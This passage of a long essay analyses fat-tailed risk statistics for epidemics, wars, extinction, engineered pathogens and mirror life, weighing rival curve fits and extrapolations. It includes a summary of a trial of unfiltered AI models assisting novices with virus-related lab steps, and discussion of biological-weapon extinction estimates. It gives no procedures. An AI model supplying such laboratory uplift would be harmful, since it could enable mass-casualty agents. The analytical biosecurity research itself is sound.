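The fitted exponent also keeps rising with the threshold. It is 0.34 above 33,000 deaths. Applying the formula from the first section to the same list gives 0.44 above 350,000, 0.62 from one million and 0.76 from ten million, although only six epidemics were that large. Lognormal data would produce this pattern, and the exponent rose in much the same way when Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal. The largest event's share of the simulated total also stayed high even though the lognormal's mean is finite, so with this few events that share is a poor test of whether the mean is infinite.

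However, the rising exponent doesn't rule out a power law. The curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted is also flatter for smaller epidemics and only gradually approaches an exponent of 0.62. There are too few epidemics with many millions of deaths to tell whether the exponent keeps rising, as it would in a lognormal, or levels off.

The table shows the chance that an epidemic reaches a given size if it kills more than 1,000 people. The first power law is from Corral and the second is from Cirillo and Taleb.

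| Deaths | Recorded | Lognormal | Power law, exponent 0.34 | Power-law tail, exponent 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25% | 21% | 18% | 22% |
| 10 million | 8.3% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 100 million | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 billion | none | 0.25% | 1.7% | 0.38% |
| 3.85 billion (half of humanity) | none | 0.07% | 1.1% | 0.14% |

All three curves fit the record closely up to 10 million deaths. For an epidemic that kills half of humanity, the simple power law gives a probability 15 times the lognormal's. The curve with exponent 0.62 gives only twice the lognormal's, because this lognormal is so wide that the two curves diverge much only at death tolls above the world's population. A somewhat narrower lognormal that still fits the record reasonably well would make such an epidemic several times less likely than this lognormal does.

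Corral's objection therefore weakens the claim of an infinite mean more than the claim that extremes dominate. The fitted lognormal has a mean of 25 million deaths per epidemic, or 14 million if no epidemic can kill more than 7.7 billion people. Even the lower figure is almost three times the recorded average. About four-fifths of it comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, which would be about one epidemic in 80.

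### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues studied the intensity of epidemics instead of total deaths. Intensity is the number of people an epidemic kills per year for every thousand alive when it began. They chose it because, unlike a death toll, it has no fixed upper limit. Their record has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls and durations for 182. They left out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so that the results would reflect the diseases themselves.

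The intensities follow a curve with a tail exponent of 0.71 over nearly four orders of magnitude. This is close to 0.62, but the two measures can rank epidemics very differently. HIV/AIDS has killed tens of millions of people, but over several decades, so its intensity is much lower than its death toll might suggest. The curve may overestimate how often the most severe pandemics occur. A commenter on the forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction* reports that the same data contain too few of them for a pure power law, and that a power law with a cut-off fits well.

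The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues kept the shape of the curve fixed but let the frequency change. At the frequency of 2000–2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would happen about once in 880 years, and one as intense as the first 72 weeks of COVID-19 once in 129 years. The paper originally gave 400 and 59 years, but *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) revised both figures. The exponent didn't change, which shows that the probabilities can be wrong even when the curve fits the tail well.

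### COVID-19 and simulated pandemics

The 2020 list counts 133,500 deaths from COVID-19. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Using the WHO estimate would make COVID-19 the fifth-deadliest epidemic on the list, but would lower the tail exponent for epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths only from 0.44 to 0.42.

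In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated pandemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. Their model runs 100,000 versions of the coming year, in which influenza viruses and new coronaviruses spread through a global population, and accounts for travel, medical care and public health measures. It gives a 1 in 20 chance per year of a pandemic that kills at least 5.6 million people, a 1 in 100 chance of one that kills at least 68 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills at least 220 million.

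The tail exponent is about 0.64 between the first two of those figures, close to the historical estimates, and about 2 between the last two. If it had stayed at 0.64, the 1-in-1,000 pandemic would have killed about 2.5 billion people. Even with the higher exponent, the 1.4 percent of simulated events that kill more than 50 million people each account for 68 percent of all the deaths.

The thinner far tail depends on assumptions about how people and governments would respond. Madhav and colleagues say that a massive pandemic might provoke stronger countermeasures than they modelled, or might cause society to collapse, killing many more people. They also leave out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and unknown pathogens. Even so, they put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, roughly three times the rate in Marani and colleagues, although Madhav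 and colleagues count total deaths and Marani and colleagues measure intensity.

### How contagion produces a fat tail

Contagion multiplies, so a small difference in how fast a disease spreads can become a huge difference in how many people it kills. Taleb points out that the growth rate can be thin-tailed even when the death toll is fat-tailed. Suppose an epidemic's growth stops at random, so that it grows by a factor of $e^G$, where $G$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The death toll then has a tail exponent of $1/m$, which is 0.62 if $m$ is 1.62. An epidemic with a $G$ of 1.62 grows about fivefold, while one with three times that $G$ grows about 130-fold. A forecaster can be fairly close on the growth rate and badly wrong about the deaths, which is one reason *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues against forecasting a pandemic with a single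 number.

But contagion doesn't have to produce a power law. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* notes that random proportional growth can produce a lognormal distribution if it stops after a fixed time. Since this kind of growth can produce either distribution, knowing that epidemics grow this way doesn't settle the disagreement over the historical list.

A similar process operates within a single pandemic. In *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, Blasius (2020) found that the numbers of cases and deaths per country and per US county followed a power law with a cut-off. Blasius proposes that the disease reaches new places at one exponential rate while cases within each place grow at another. Cases have had the longest to grow in the places reached first, so a few of these places account for most of the cases. The ratio of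 the two rates sets the power law's exponent.

### What limits an epidemic

An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In the standard model of a well-mixed population, a disease whose first cases each infect two others eventually infects about 80 percent of people. Among 8 billion people, that would mean about 64 million deaths if the disease killed 1 percent of those infected, and 3.2 billion if it killed half. Each disease therefore has its own maximum death toll, which has little effect on how fat the tail is at tolls far below it. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models annual influenza mortality with a bounded power law, which sets such a maximum.

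People also change their behaviour, usually long before a disease runs out of hosts. *A model of behavioural response to risk accurately predicts the statistical distribution*, a study of COVID-19 infections, models people as taking more precautions the further their estimated risk rises above a level they accept. When infections are common, the number of new infections is roughly the accepted risk, times the number of susceptible people, times the ratio of actual to estimated infections. If estimates were accurate, new infections would stay under control however widely the disease had spread. But people respond to estimates that can be wrong, and in the model the number of new infections still follows a power law.

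Medicine has weakened many old threats. Antibiotics can treat plague, which caused the two deadliest epidemics on the list. But removing every plague outbreak raises the exponent for epidemics above 350,000 deaths only from 0.44 to 0.51, so plague alone doesn't explain the fat tail. Our World in Data credits international coordination against HIV/AIDS with preventing millions of deaths, and notes that global testing for new influenza strains helps keep vaccines up to date.

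Deadlier diseases can also spread less. Ebola makes people severely ill with distinctive symptoms and spreads by direct contact, so it is less likely to travel widely. Madhav and colleagues estimate that Ebola and similar fevers kill an average of 26,000 people a year, compared with 2.5 million for respiratory pandemics. This trade-off is much weaker if people can infect others long before they fall ill. Untreated HIV is nearly always fatal, but it can spread for years before causing serious illness. An engineered pathogen might also combine traits that rarely occur together in nature.

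### Using ancient plagues to judge modern risks

Old records leave out many smaller epidemics. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* extracted 5,338 epidemic records from a Chinese compendium covering 2,500 years, and only 247 of them predate the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. According to the study, better documentation may explain part of the later increase. The list of 72 epidemics also has few early entries, with only 12 that began before 1500. Their median death toll is about 190,000, compared with 50,000 for the 60 since then. If chroniclers missed medium-sized epidemics but recorded the largest, the tail will look fatter than it was.

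The recorded tolls are also rough. Estimates for the Plague of Justinian range from 25 million to 100 million. Cirillo and Taleb changed each toll at random by up to 20 percent, repeated this 10,000 times, and always found $\xi$ above 1. They got similar results after deleting up to a tenth of the epidemics at random. But 20 percent is small compared with the fourfold range of the Justinian estimates, and chroniclers didn't omit epidemics at random.

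Scaled to today's larger population, the Black Death would have killed 2.7 billion people and the Plague of Justinian 2.2 billion. Cirillo and Taleb report that their conclusions also hold for tolls rescaled this way. The rescaling does not show whether a modern plague could kill so large a share. Some changes since those plagues make that more likely, and others less likely.

Fourteenth-century doctors had no antibiotics or vaccines, but diseases then took years to cross a continent. In 2003, one person with SARS infected ten others in a Hong Kong hotel. Six of them flew abroad, and within days of Hong Kong's first reported case there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Madhav and colleagues add that diseases are jumping from animals to humans more often.

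Marani and colleagues allow for changes in how often epidemics begin, but not in how severe they become. They estimate a wait of 880 years for another epidemic like that of 1918 by combining the recent frequency of new epidemics with a range of severities from before 1945. The wait should be longer if medicine now stops more epidemics early, but it could be shorter if travel spreads them to more people before anyone responds.

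## Extending a fitted curve beyond the largest recorded event

No war or epidemic on record has killed half of humanity, so estimating the probability of a disaster that large requires extending a fitted curve beyond the data. If the curve has a fat tail, the part beyond the data can matter more than the part the data covers.

### What a record leaves out

In a sample of 100 events from a power law with tail exponent 1.1 and minimum size 1, the largest event will typically have a size of about $100^{1/1.1}$, or 66. The true mean is 11, but events up to size 66 contribute only 3.8 of that. The remaining two-thirds comes from events larger than any in the record.

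Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates this hidden share of the mean. Averaged over many records of $n$ events, it is

$$\Gamma\left(2-\frac{1}{a}\right)n^{1/a-1}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, whose value here is close to 1. For exponent 1.1 and 100 events the share is 63 percent. It shrinks as the eleventh root of $n$, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many events.

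Sample means are right when averaged over many records, because the few records that contain an enormous event overestimate the true mean by enough to offset the rest. But any single record probably underestimates it. In Taleb's simulations with exponent 1.25 and 1,000 events, the sample mean fell below the true mean about 80 percent of the time.

If events are independent, then after $n$ of them the next has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of breaking the record, however fat the tail is. The fatness of the tail determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. After 100 events from an exponential distribution, a new record typically beats the old one by about a fifth. With Clauset's exponent of 0.53 for wars between states, a war that broke the record set by the Second World War would have a 30 percent chance of being at least ten times as large.

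*Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) tested models on past earthquakes as if they had not yet happened. In May 2008, the Wenchuan earthquake and its aftershocks pushed the number of quakes far above the count in any simulation. To estimate the probability of that month's count, the researchers fitted a power law to the top 30 percent of simulated counts and extended it. The estimate varied when they used other shares, from the top 10 to the top 50 percent, but it was always extremely small. In some cases, they could not get a stable estimate.

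*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) extends power laws for cyber losses to events 1,000 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in its data. On average, the fitted curves imply an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years.

### Hanson's two endings for the curve

Hanson extended the power law for war deaths, with exponent 0.41, to human extinction. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but no data show how the curve ends at that limit, so Hanson tried two possibilities. Let $S$ be the death toll the power law would give if the population were unlimited, $T$ the actual population and $D$ the number who die.

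In the first version, $D$ equals $S$ until it reaches $T$, and any larger event kills everyone. This assumes that people differ little in their ability to survive, and it gives roughly a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. The second version has a softer limit:

$$\frac{1}{D}=\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{T}$$

In this model, some people are much more likely to survive than others because they live far away, have stores of wealth, or are healthier or better defended. An event with $S$ equal to the world's population kills half of it, and one nine times as severe kills 90 percent. The chance that everyone dies falls to less than one in 3 million a year. The chance that fewer than 100 people remain, which Hanson considers too few for humanity to recover, is one in 500,000.

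So the risk of extinction changes about 500-fold, although the data and the exponent stay the same. The expected number of deaths changes much less. Events that kill more than half of humanity account for 73 percent of expected deaths under the hard limit and 60 percent under the soft one. Hanson's claim that most of the expected harm lies in the largest events therefore doesn't depend on how the curve ends, as long as the power law holds up to that point.

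How the curve ends affects what might save people. With a hard limit, a disaster almost never leaves a population near the minimum, so only prevention helps. With a soft limit, a refuge that saved a few more people could keep the population above that minimum.

### Shalizi's objection

In *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that the giant disasters predicted by extrapolating beyond the largest recorded event come from assuming a pure power law, which the data rarely support. The main evidence is *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), in which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied their fitting procedure to 24 quantities that other researchers had said follow power laws.

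Seven of the 24 quantities were inconsistent with a power law. The other 17 were consistent with one, but only the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick* fitted it well and had no plausible alternative. The lognormal was implausible for only one quantity. For almost a dozen quantities, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one. The cut-off multiplies the density by $e^{-x/L}$, which makes events much larger than $L$ extremely rare.

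| Record | Pure power law | Lognormal | Power law with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–1980 | plausible | plausible | no clear improvement |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | plausible | plausible | no clear improvement |
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | plausible | plausible | no clear improvement |
| California earthquakes, 1910–1992 | ruled out | fits better | fits clearly better |
| US wildfires, 1986–1996 | ruled out | fits better | fits clearly better |

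The earthquake result is weaker evidence against Hanson than it seems, because it concerns how strongly the ground moved, while Hanson's exponent of 0.41 describes deaths. The result for wars is more relevant because it uses battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries, but there the test can't distinguish the power law from the alternative distributions. Shalizi is right that these data give no real support for extending the curve to extinction, but they are also only weak evidence against doing so.

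When the statistics are inconclusive, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend looking at what causes the events. The later study of escalation found no sign that large wars between states tend to subside, though it had data on only a few such wars. Clauset and colleagues still see reason to expect some limit, because states that escalate year after year have to keep building new capacity or taking more resources from civilians, which becomes politically and logistically difficult.

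### Could a war kill everyone?

The researcher Stephen Clare put the chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099 at 0.95 percent, or about 0.012 percent a year. Clare started from Braumoeller's fitted power law, which gives each war about a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths, combined this with a rate of one new war every two years, and lowered the result somewhat in case large wars have become less likely. The curve from Clauset's 2018 study gives a similar figure of 0.017 percent a year, which ranges from 0.007 to 0.046 percent when its exponent is moved one standard error either way.

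Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, got a far lower answer in *Can a war cause human extinction?* Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of years since 1816 and settled on an annual extinction risk of about 6 in $10^{14}$, or one extinction in 16 trillion years.

A second analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. Grilo calculated the share of humanity that died in conflicts each year, then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller parts of the tail, showing how much the threshold matters.

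| Years included in the fit | Smallest share killed | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Deadliest 48 percent | 0.034 percent | 0.012 percent |
| Deadliest 22 percent | 0.1 percent | about 0.001 percent |
| Deadliest 32 years | about 0.6 percent | 9 in $10^{12}$ |

The method reproduces Clare's figure when it includes almost half the years. The risk then drops sharply because the curve falls much faster above 0.1 percent. Grilo argues that the largest events in the data are the best guide to even larger ones, and that 32 years are enough for a reliable fit.

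Extending the line is the weakest step. The death tolls of the 32 years, as shares of humanity, span less than a factor of two. The worst year killed 0.99 percent of humanity, and Grilo extends the line from there by a factor of 100. The deadliest years also come from the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648, so the 32 points may reflect little more than one war. Grilo multiplied that war's recorded deaths by about twelve to allow for missing records, using rough guesses from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data. Without that correction, the deadliest years would be those of the two world wars.

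Clauset, whom Grilo consulted on the first analysis, warned that chance affects the largest events most, so even a true power law will often appear to bend at the end. A result in Taleb's paper shows how large the effect is. The largest of $n$ independent events appears to have a frequency of $1/n$, but nine times in ten the true chance of exceeding it is between $1/(20n)$ and $3/n$. Grilo also fitted the power laws as straight lines on logarithmic axes, a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman advise against.

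The result also depends on whether the curve is fitted to years or to whole wars, and neither unit is ideal. Grilo correctly reasons that a century-long war with 8 billion deaths wouldn't end humanity, because people would keep having children. Clare rightly replies that the years of a long war are not independent, so treating each one as a separate draw breaks an assumption of the method.

The death toll also can't exceed the world population. A power law gives the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion the same probability as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though the second step is impossible. Grilo correctly concludes that the curve must bend downwards at some point, but the population limit doesn't show where. Both of Hanson's versions stay within that limit, yet they differ 500-fold.

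#### Averaging over the curves

Grilo's 111 distributions give very different estimates of the annual risk of extinction. In the second analysis, the median estimate is zero, the mean is 0.6 percent, and the 95th percentile is about 5 percent. Grilo points out that humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 if the annual risk had been 5 percent. Grilo prefers the median because a few distributions with estimates that high can largely determine the mean.

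Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on the first analysis, objected that someone who doesn't know which curve is right should average the curves' probabilities, which again gives the predictive distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives Clare's figure a 10 percent chance of being right and Grilo's 9 in $10^{12}$ a 90 percent chance. The average is about one in 80,000 a year, more than a million times Grilo's figure. To stay near Grilo's figure, the forecaster would have to be almost certain that the power law is wrong, and the data can't justify that. A plain mean of all 111 curves isn't a good answer either, because it gives curves that are absurd in light of the historical record as much weight as the rest.

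#### New weapons

Clare's other objection is that wars have changed. Machine guns, bombers and global alliances made the Second World War possible, and nuclear weapons have changed the range of outcomes again. Grilo answers that weapons also improved a great deal between 1400 and 2000, yet the tail in those data still falls steeply. This answer is less convincing because the data include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

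Greenblatt similarly pointed out that applying Grilo's method to two centuries of deaths from asteroid impacts would imply practically no chance of an impact that killed a billion people. Astronomers have better evidence about large impacts than a death count. For wars, the equivalent evidence would be studies of what modern weapons can do. From this kind of evidence, Grilo has estimated the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.5 in 10 billion. That is still tiny, but it is about 60 times the figure from the 32 deadliest years.

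Clare has since accepted that the original estimate was too high and should have given more weight to other curves, but thinks Grilo overcorrects. That seems fair, because the power law is a doubtful basis for the 0.012 percent figure, and the data are far too weak to establish a risk as low as one in billions or trillions.

### Catastrophes by share of humanity killed

The worst catastrophes often combine several kinds of disaster. Famine had weakened many of the people the Black Death killed, and most deaths in the Taiping rebellion came from hunger and disease. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counts wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters together, measuring each by the share of the world's population it killed.

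Steinhardt finds 17 events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, or about two a century. Above 1 percent, the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, which is a power law with exponent 1. Events that kill 10 percent should therefore happen about once in 500 years, which gives a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years. That rate implies only about one such event since 1500, so it rests on very little data.

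This rule implies that smaller catastrophes, those killing at least 0.1 percent, should happen once every five years, but the record has one about every 12 years. Historians may have missed some, or the curve may get steeper as size increases, as a lognormal does. Steinhardt suspects that gaps in the records also explain why catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Since about 1960, catastrophes have been unusually rare, partly because famines have declined.

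Steinhardt also suggests using the past as a partial guide to which new technologies are dangerous. People have invented many things without causing a catastrophe on this scale, so newness alone is weak evidence of danger. A technology deserves more concern if it shares features with past causes, such as the ability to copy itself, an effect on the whole world at once, or usefulness to groups seeking power. Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons both have features like these.

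Steinhardt doesn't extend the rule to human extinction. With a hard limit, the rule would give a one in 5,000 chance of extinction each year. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and at that rate the chance of lasting so long would be about 1 in $10^{26}$. The rate must have been far lower for most of that time, unless it is a mistake to use our own survival as evidence.

### What survival can tell us

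Several researchers have argued that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, because nobody can look back and find that their own species died out, however dangerous its past was. Tegmark and Bostrom relied on this point when they corrected the safety argument for the Brookhaven collider. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they looked for a limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that doesn't depend on the Earth's own survival.

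Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) used a simple model to argue that this selection effect makes people underestimate the risk. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some long period, and leaves observers alive only one time in ten. Then 5 percent of possible histories contain both an eruption and observers, and 50 percent contain observers but no eruption. Observers therefore find an eruption in their past only 9 percent of the time, although its true probability is 50 percent. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave that name to the unobservable part of history.

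Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this does not bias estimates from the historical record. The same numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose an observer who finds no eruption wants to know whether its probability was 50 or 10 percent. The observer can use both the absence of an eruption and the existence of observers as evidence. Among histories with observers, 91 percent have no eruption in the first case and 99 percent in the second, so the absence of an eruption alone is almost no evidence. The probability that observers exist is 55 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second. Together, the two facts favour the lower risk by a factor of 1.8, the same as if eruptions posed no threat to observers.

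In a forum discussion of the paper opened by Rose (2024), the economist Philip Trammell compared survival to a run of dry weather. If the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, surviving a year lowers the probability that the risk is 1 in 2 from 50 to 36 percent. If those were instead the possible annual chances of rain, a year without rain would have the same effect. Concluding from a short dry spell that it never rains would be a mistake whether or not rain kills the observer.

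Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the result can depend on how people reason about their own existence. One approach is to treat yourself as someone picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. With two inhabited planets instead of one, this approach gives 38.5 percent instead of 36. Finnveden still doubts that there is a significant selection effect. Trammell attributes the difference to the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle about whether we should expect to live early or late in history.

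Thomas's argument seems right, and it means that humanity's survival is evidence against high rates of natural extinction after all. The selection effect barely affects Steinhardt's counts, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves plenty of people to record it. But survival is informative only about dangers that have existed for a long time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and at Clare's original rate of 0.012 percent a year, humanity would have had a 99 percent chance of surviving that long.

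## Calculations for technologies without a record: synthetic biology and nanotechnology

Fitting a curve requires past events, and synthetic biology and nanotechnology have hardly any. Synthetic biology is the design of organisms, or parts of organisms, that don't exist in nature. The nanotechnology that worries risk researchers is a hypothetical way to manufacture objects molecule by molecule. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* lists both as emerging risks. Anyone estimating either risk has to calculate it from assumptions about biology, physics and how people would respond.

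Synthetic biology and nanotechnology are said to have fat tails because their most dangerous products could copy themselves. A single replicator of this kind can multiply as far as its food supply allows, so a small first release doesn't limit the damage as it would with a spilled poison, which can't kill more people than there are lethal doses in the spill.

### How the speed of containment sets the tail

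Suppose a replicator doubles every week, and responders take two weeks on average to contain it, with the same chance of success at every moment. This is the earlier model of growth that stops at random, so the tail exponent is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. The stopping rate is 0.5 per week and the growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per week, which gives an exponent of 0.72. About one release in 21,000 would then grow at least a millionfold before responders contained it.

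| Average time to containment | Tail exponent | Chance of growing a thousandfold | Chance of growing a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.44 | 1 in 21,000 | 2 in 1 billion |
| Two weeks | 0.72 | 1 in 146 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Four weeks | 0.36 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 146 |

Cutting the average time from two weeks to one makes millionfold growth 21,000 times rarer. It also makes the mean size finite, at 3.3 times the first release.

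Uncertainty about the average containment time also raises the estimated chance of extreme growth. If averages of one week and two weeks are equally plausible, the chance of millionfold growth is about 1 in 43,000, and nearly all of it comes from the two-week case. Assuming an average of a week and a half would give about 1 in 590,000.

The tail would be thinner if the chance of containment rose as the replicator spread, and fatter if it fell, as with the fires in the earlier example. The model also assumes that containment can sometimes take a very long time. If responders always succeeded within ten weeks, no release could grow much more than a thousandfold.

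The example also leaves out the replicator's own limits. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that a real replicator would probably wear out or suffer damage after making a finite number of copies. Wear slows growth but doesn't stop it, unless each replicator makes fewer than one working successor on average. Food and space also eventually run out.

### Three estimates for engineered disease

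Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction. They found good reasons to think this chance is small. A disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. No known disease combines the worst levels of all the necessary traits. But introduced diseases have nearly destroyed whole peoples. The Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America lost 98 percent of their population after contact with Europeans.

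With no record of such a catastrophe to use, they tried three methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 100 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 1.6 in 1 million to 8 in 100,000 |
| Power laws for attacks and wars | 5 in 100,000 to 1.4 in 10,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey was informal, and only its 2 percent figure is for engineered pandemics. Its lower figure is the median answer for natural pandemics.

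The second method starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research on dangerous pathogens at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. They call this assumption "somewhat arbitrary", and the estimated extinction risk is directly proportional to it.

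The third method extends a power law, as Hanson did for wars. For attacks with chemical and biological weapons, the exponent is 0.5, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or 14 in a million. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks this large end in extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 in a million. For wars, the method uses Hanson's exponent of 0.41 and a rate of one new war every two years. Assuming that biological weapons are responsible in a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those wars end in extinction, the annual risk is 5 in 10 million.

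Besides the enormous extrapolation, the calculation for attacks has two problems that make the estimate too high. It assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but the Gryphon assessment lists 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents over about four decades, and only two of them seem to have killed anyone. The fitted curve also appears to count injuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas injured thousands of people on the Tokyo subway but killed about a dozen. The exponent matters even more, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the estimate 87-fold.

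Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe all three results as rough guesses. They think the second and third may be too low, because historical data can't reflect technology that makes biological weapons much easier to build.

They then ask whether prevention would be worth the money, supposing that $250 billion spent on health systems over a century would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percent of its value. If all future generations count equally, saving a year of life costs between 13 cents and $1,600, far less than with measures against small attacks. If future years are discounted at 1 to 5 percent a year, the second and third methods give costs of $110,000 to $16 million, which is worse value than ordinary health care. The case for prevention therefore depends on how much future people count, as well as on the disputed probabilities.

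### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

If technology lets more people make dangerous organisms, releases could become more frequent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models might help novices do this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The rest had only the internet.

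Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent range for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from 0.25 to 2.6.

A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. More people with AI than people without it completed 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

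The trial is good evidence against a large effect of mid-2025 models on complete novices working alone. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from the much stronger models available now, or a larger effect on people with some training. The trial also concerns how many people could make something, and that number affects how many releases there are but not how far each one spreads. In the containment example, 1.4 times as many releases would mean 1.4 times as many disasters of every size, with the exponent unchanged.

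### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 authors include researchers who had hoped to create them one day. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the group expects mirror bacteria to escape much of this recognition in people, animals and plants. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. In the worst case, which the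 group couldn't rule out, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

Weitzman's reassuring argument about natural selection doesn't apply to mirror life. Evolution changes organisms step by step and can't reverse all their molecules at once, so it has never produced mirror life.

In the containment example, a mirror organism that nobody could stop would have a stopping rate near zero. Its releases might then either die out early or spread around the world, with little in between, so the sizes of its disasters wouldn't follow a power law. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and places but couldn't reverse a global spread. Engineered safeguards could make the first escape less likely, but they might fail, and someone could later build a version without them.

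The biological evidence is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the breakdown that normally helps the immune system respond, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without creating the danger. The group therefore recommends studying how individual mirror molecules affect immune systems, and allows that new evidence may be reassuring.

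Before the warning, governments had funded some of this work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) identified two US grants from 2019, totaling nearly $4 million, for designing and building mirror cells. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports no known current attempts to build mirror organisms. However, a group of experts warned in late 2025 that progress on mirror molecules and on ordinary synthetic cells could together make them easier to build.

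Institutions have responded quickly, but mostly with advice. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, signatories to a statement at a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In a brief quoted by the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rate the risks from separate mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

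In 2026 the debate turned to how to enforce restraint. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first organism exists, because there may be few warning signs and no effective defence afterwards. They want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it, and to work with China on shared limits. At a meeting in Geneva covered by GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of broad global rules. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to draft recommendations. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

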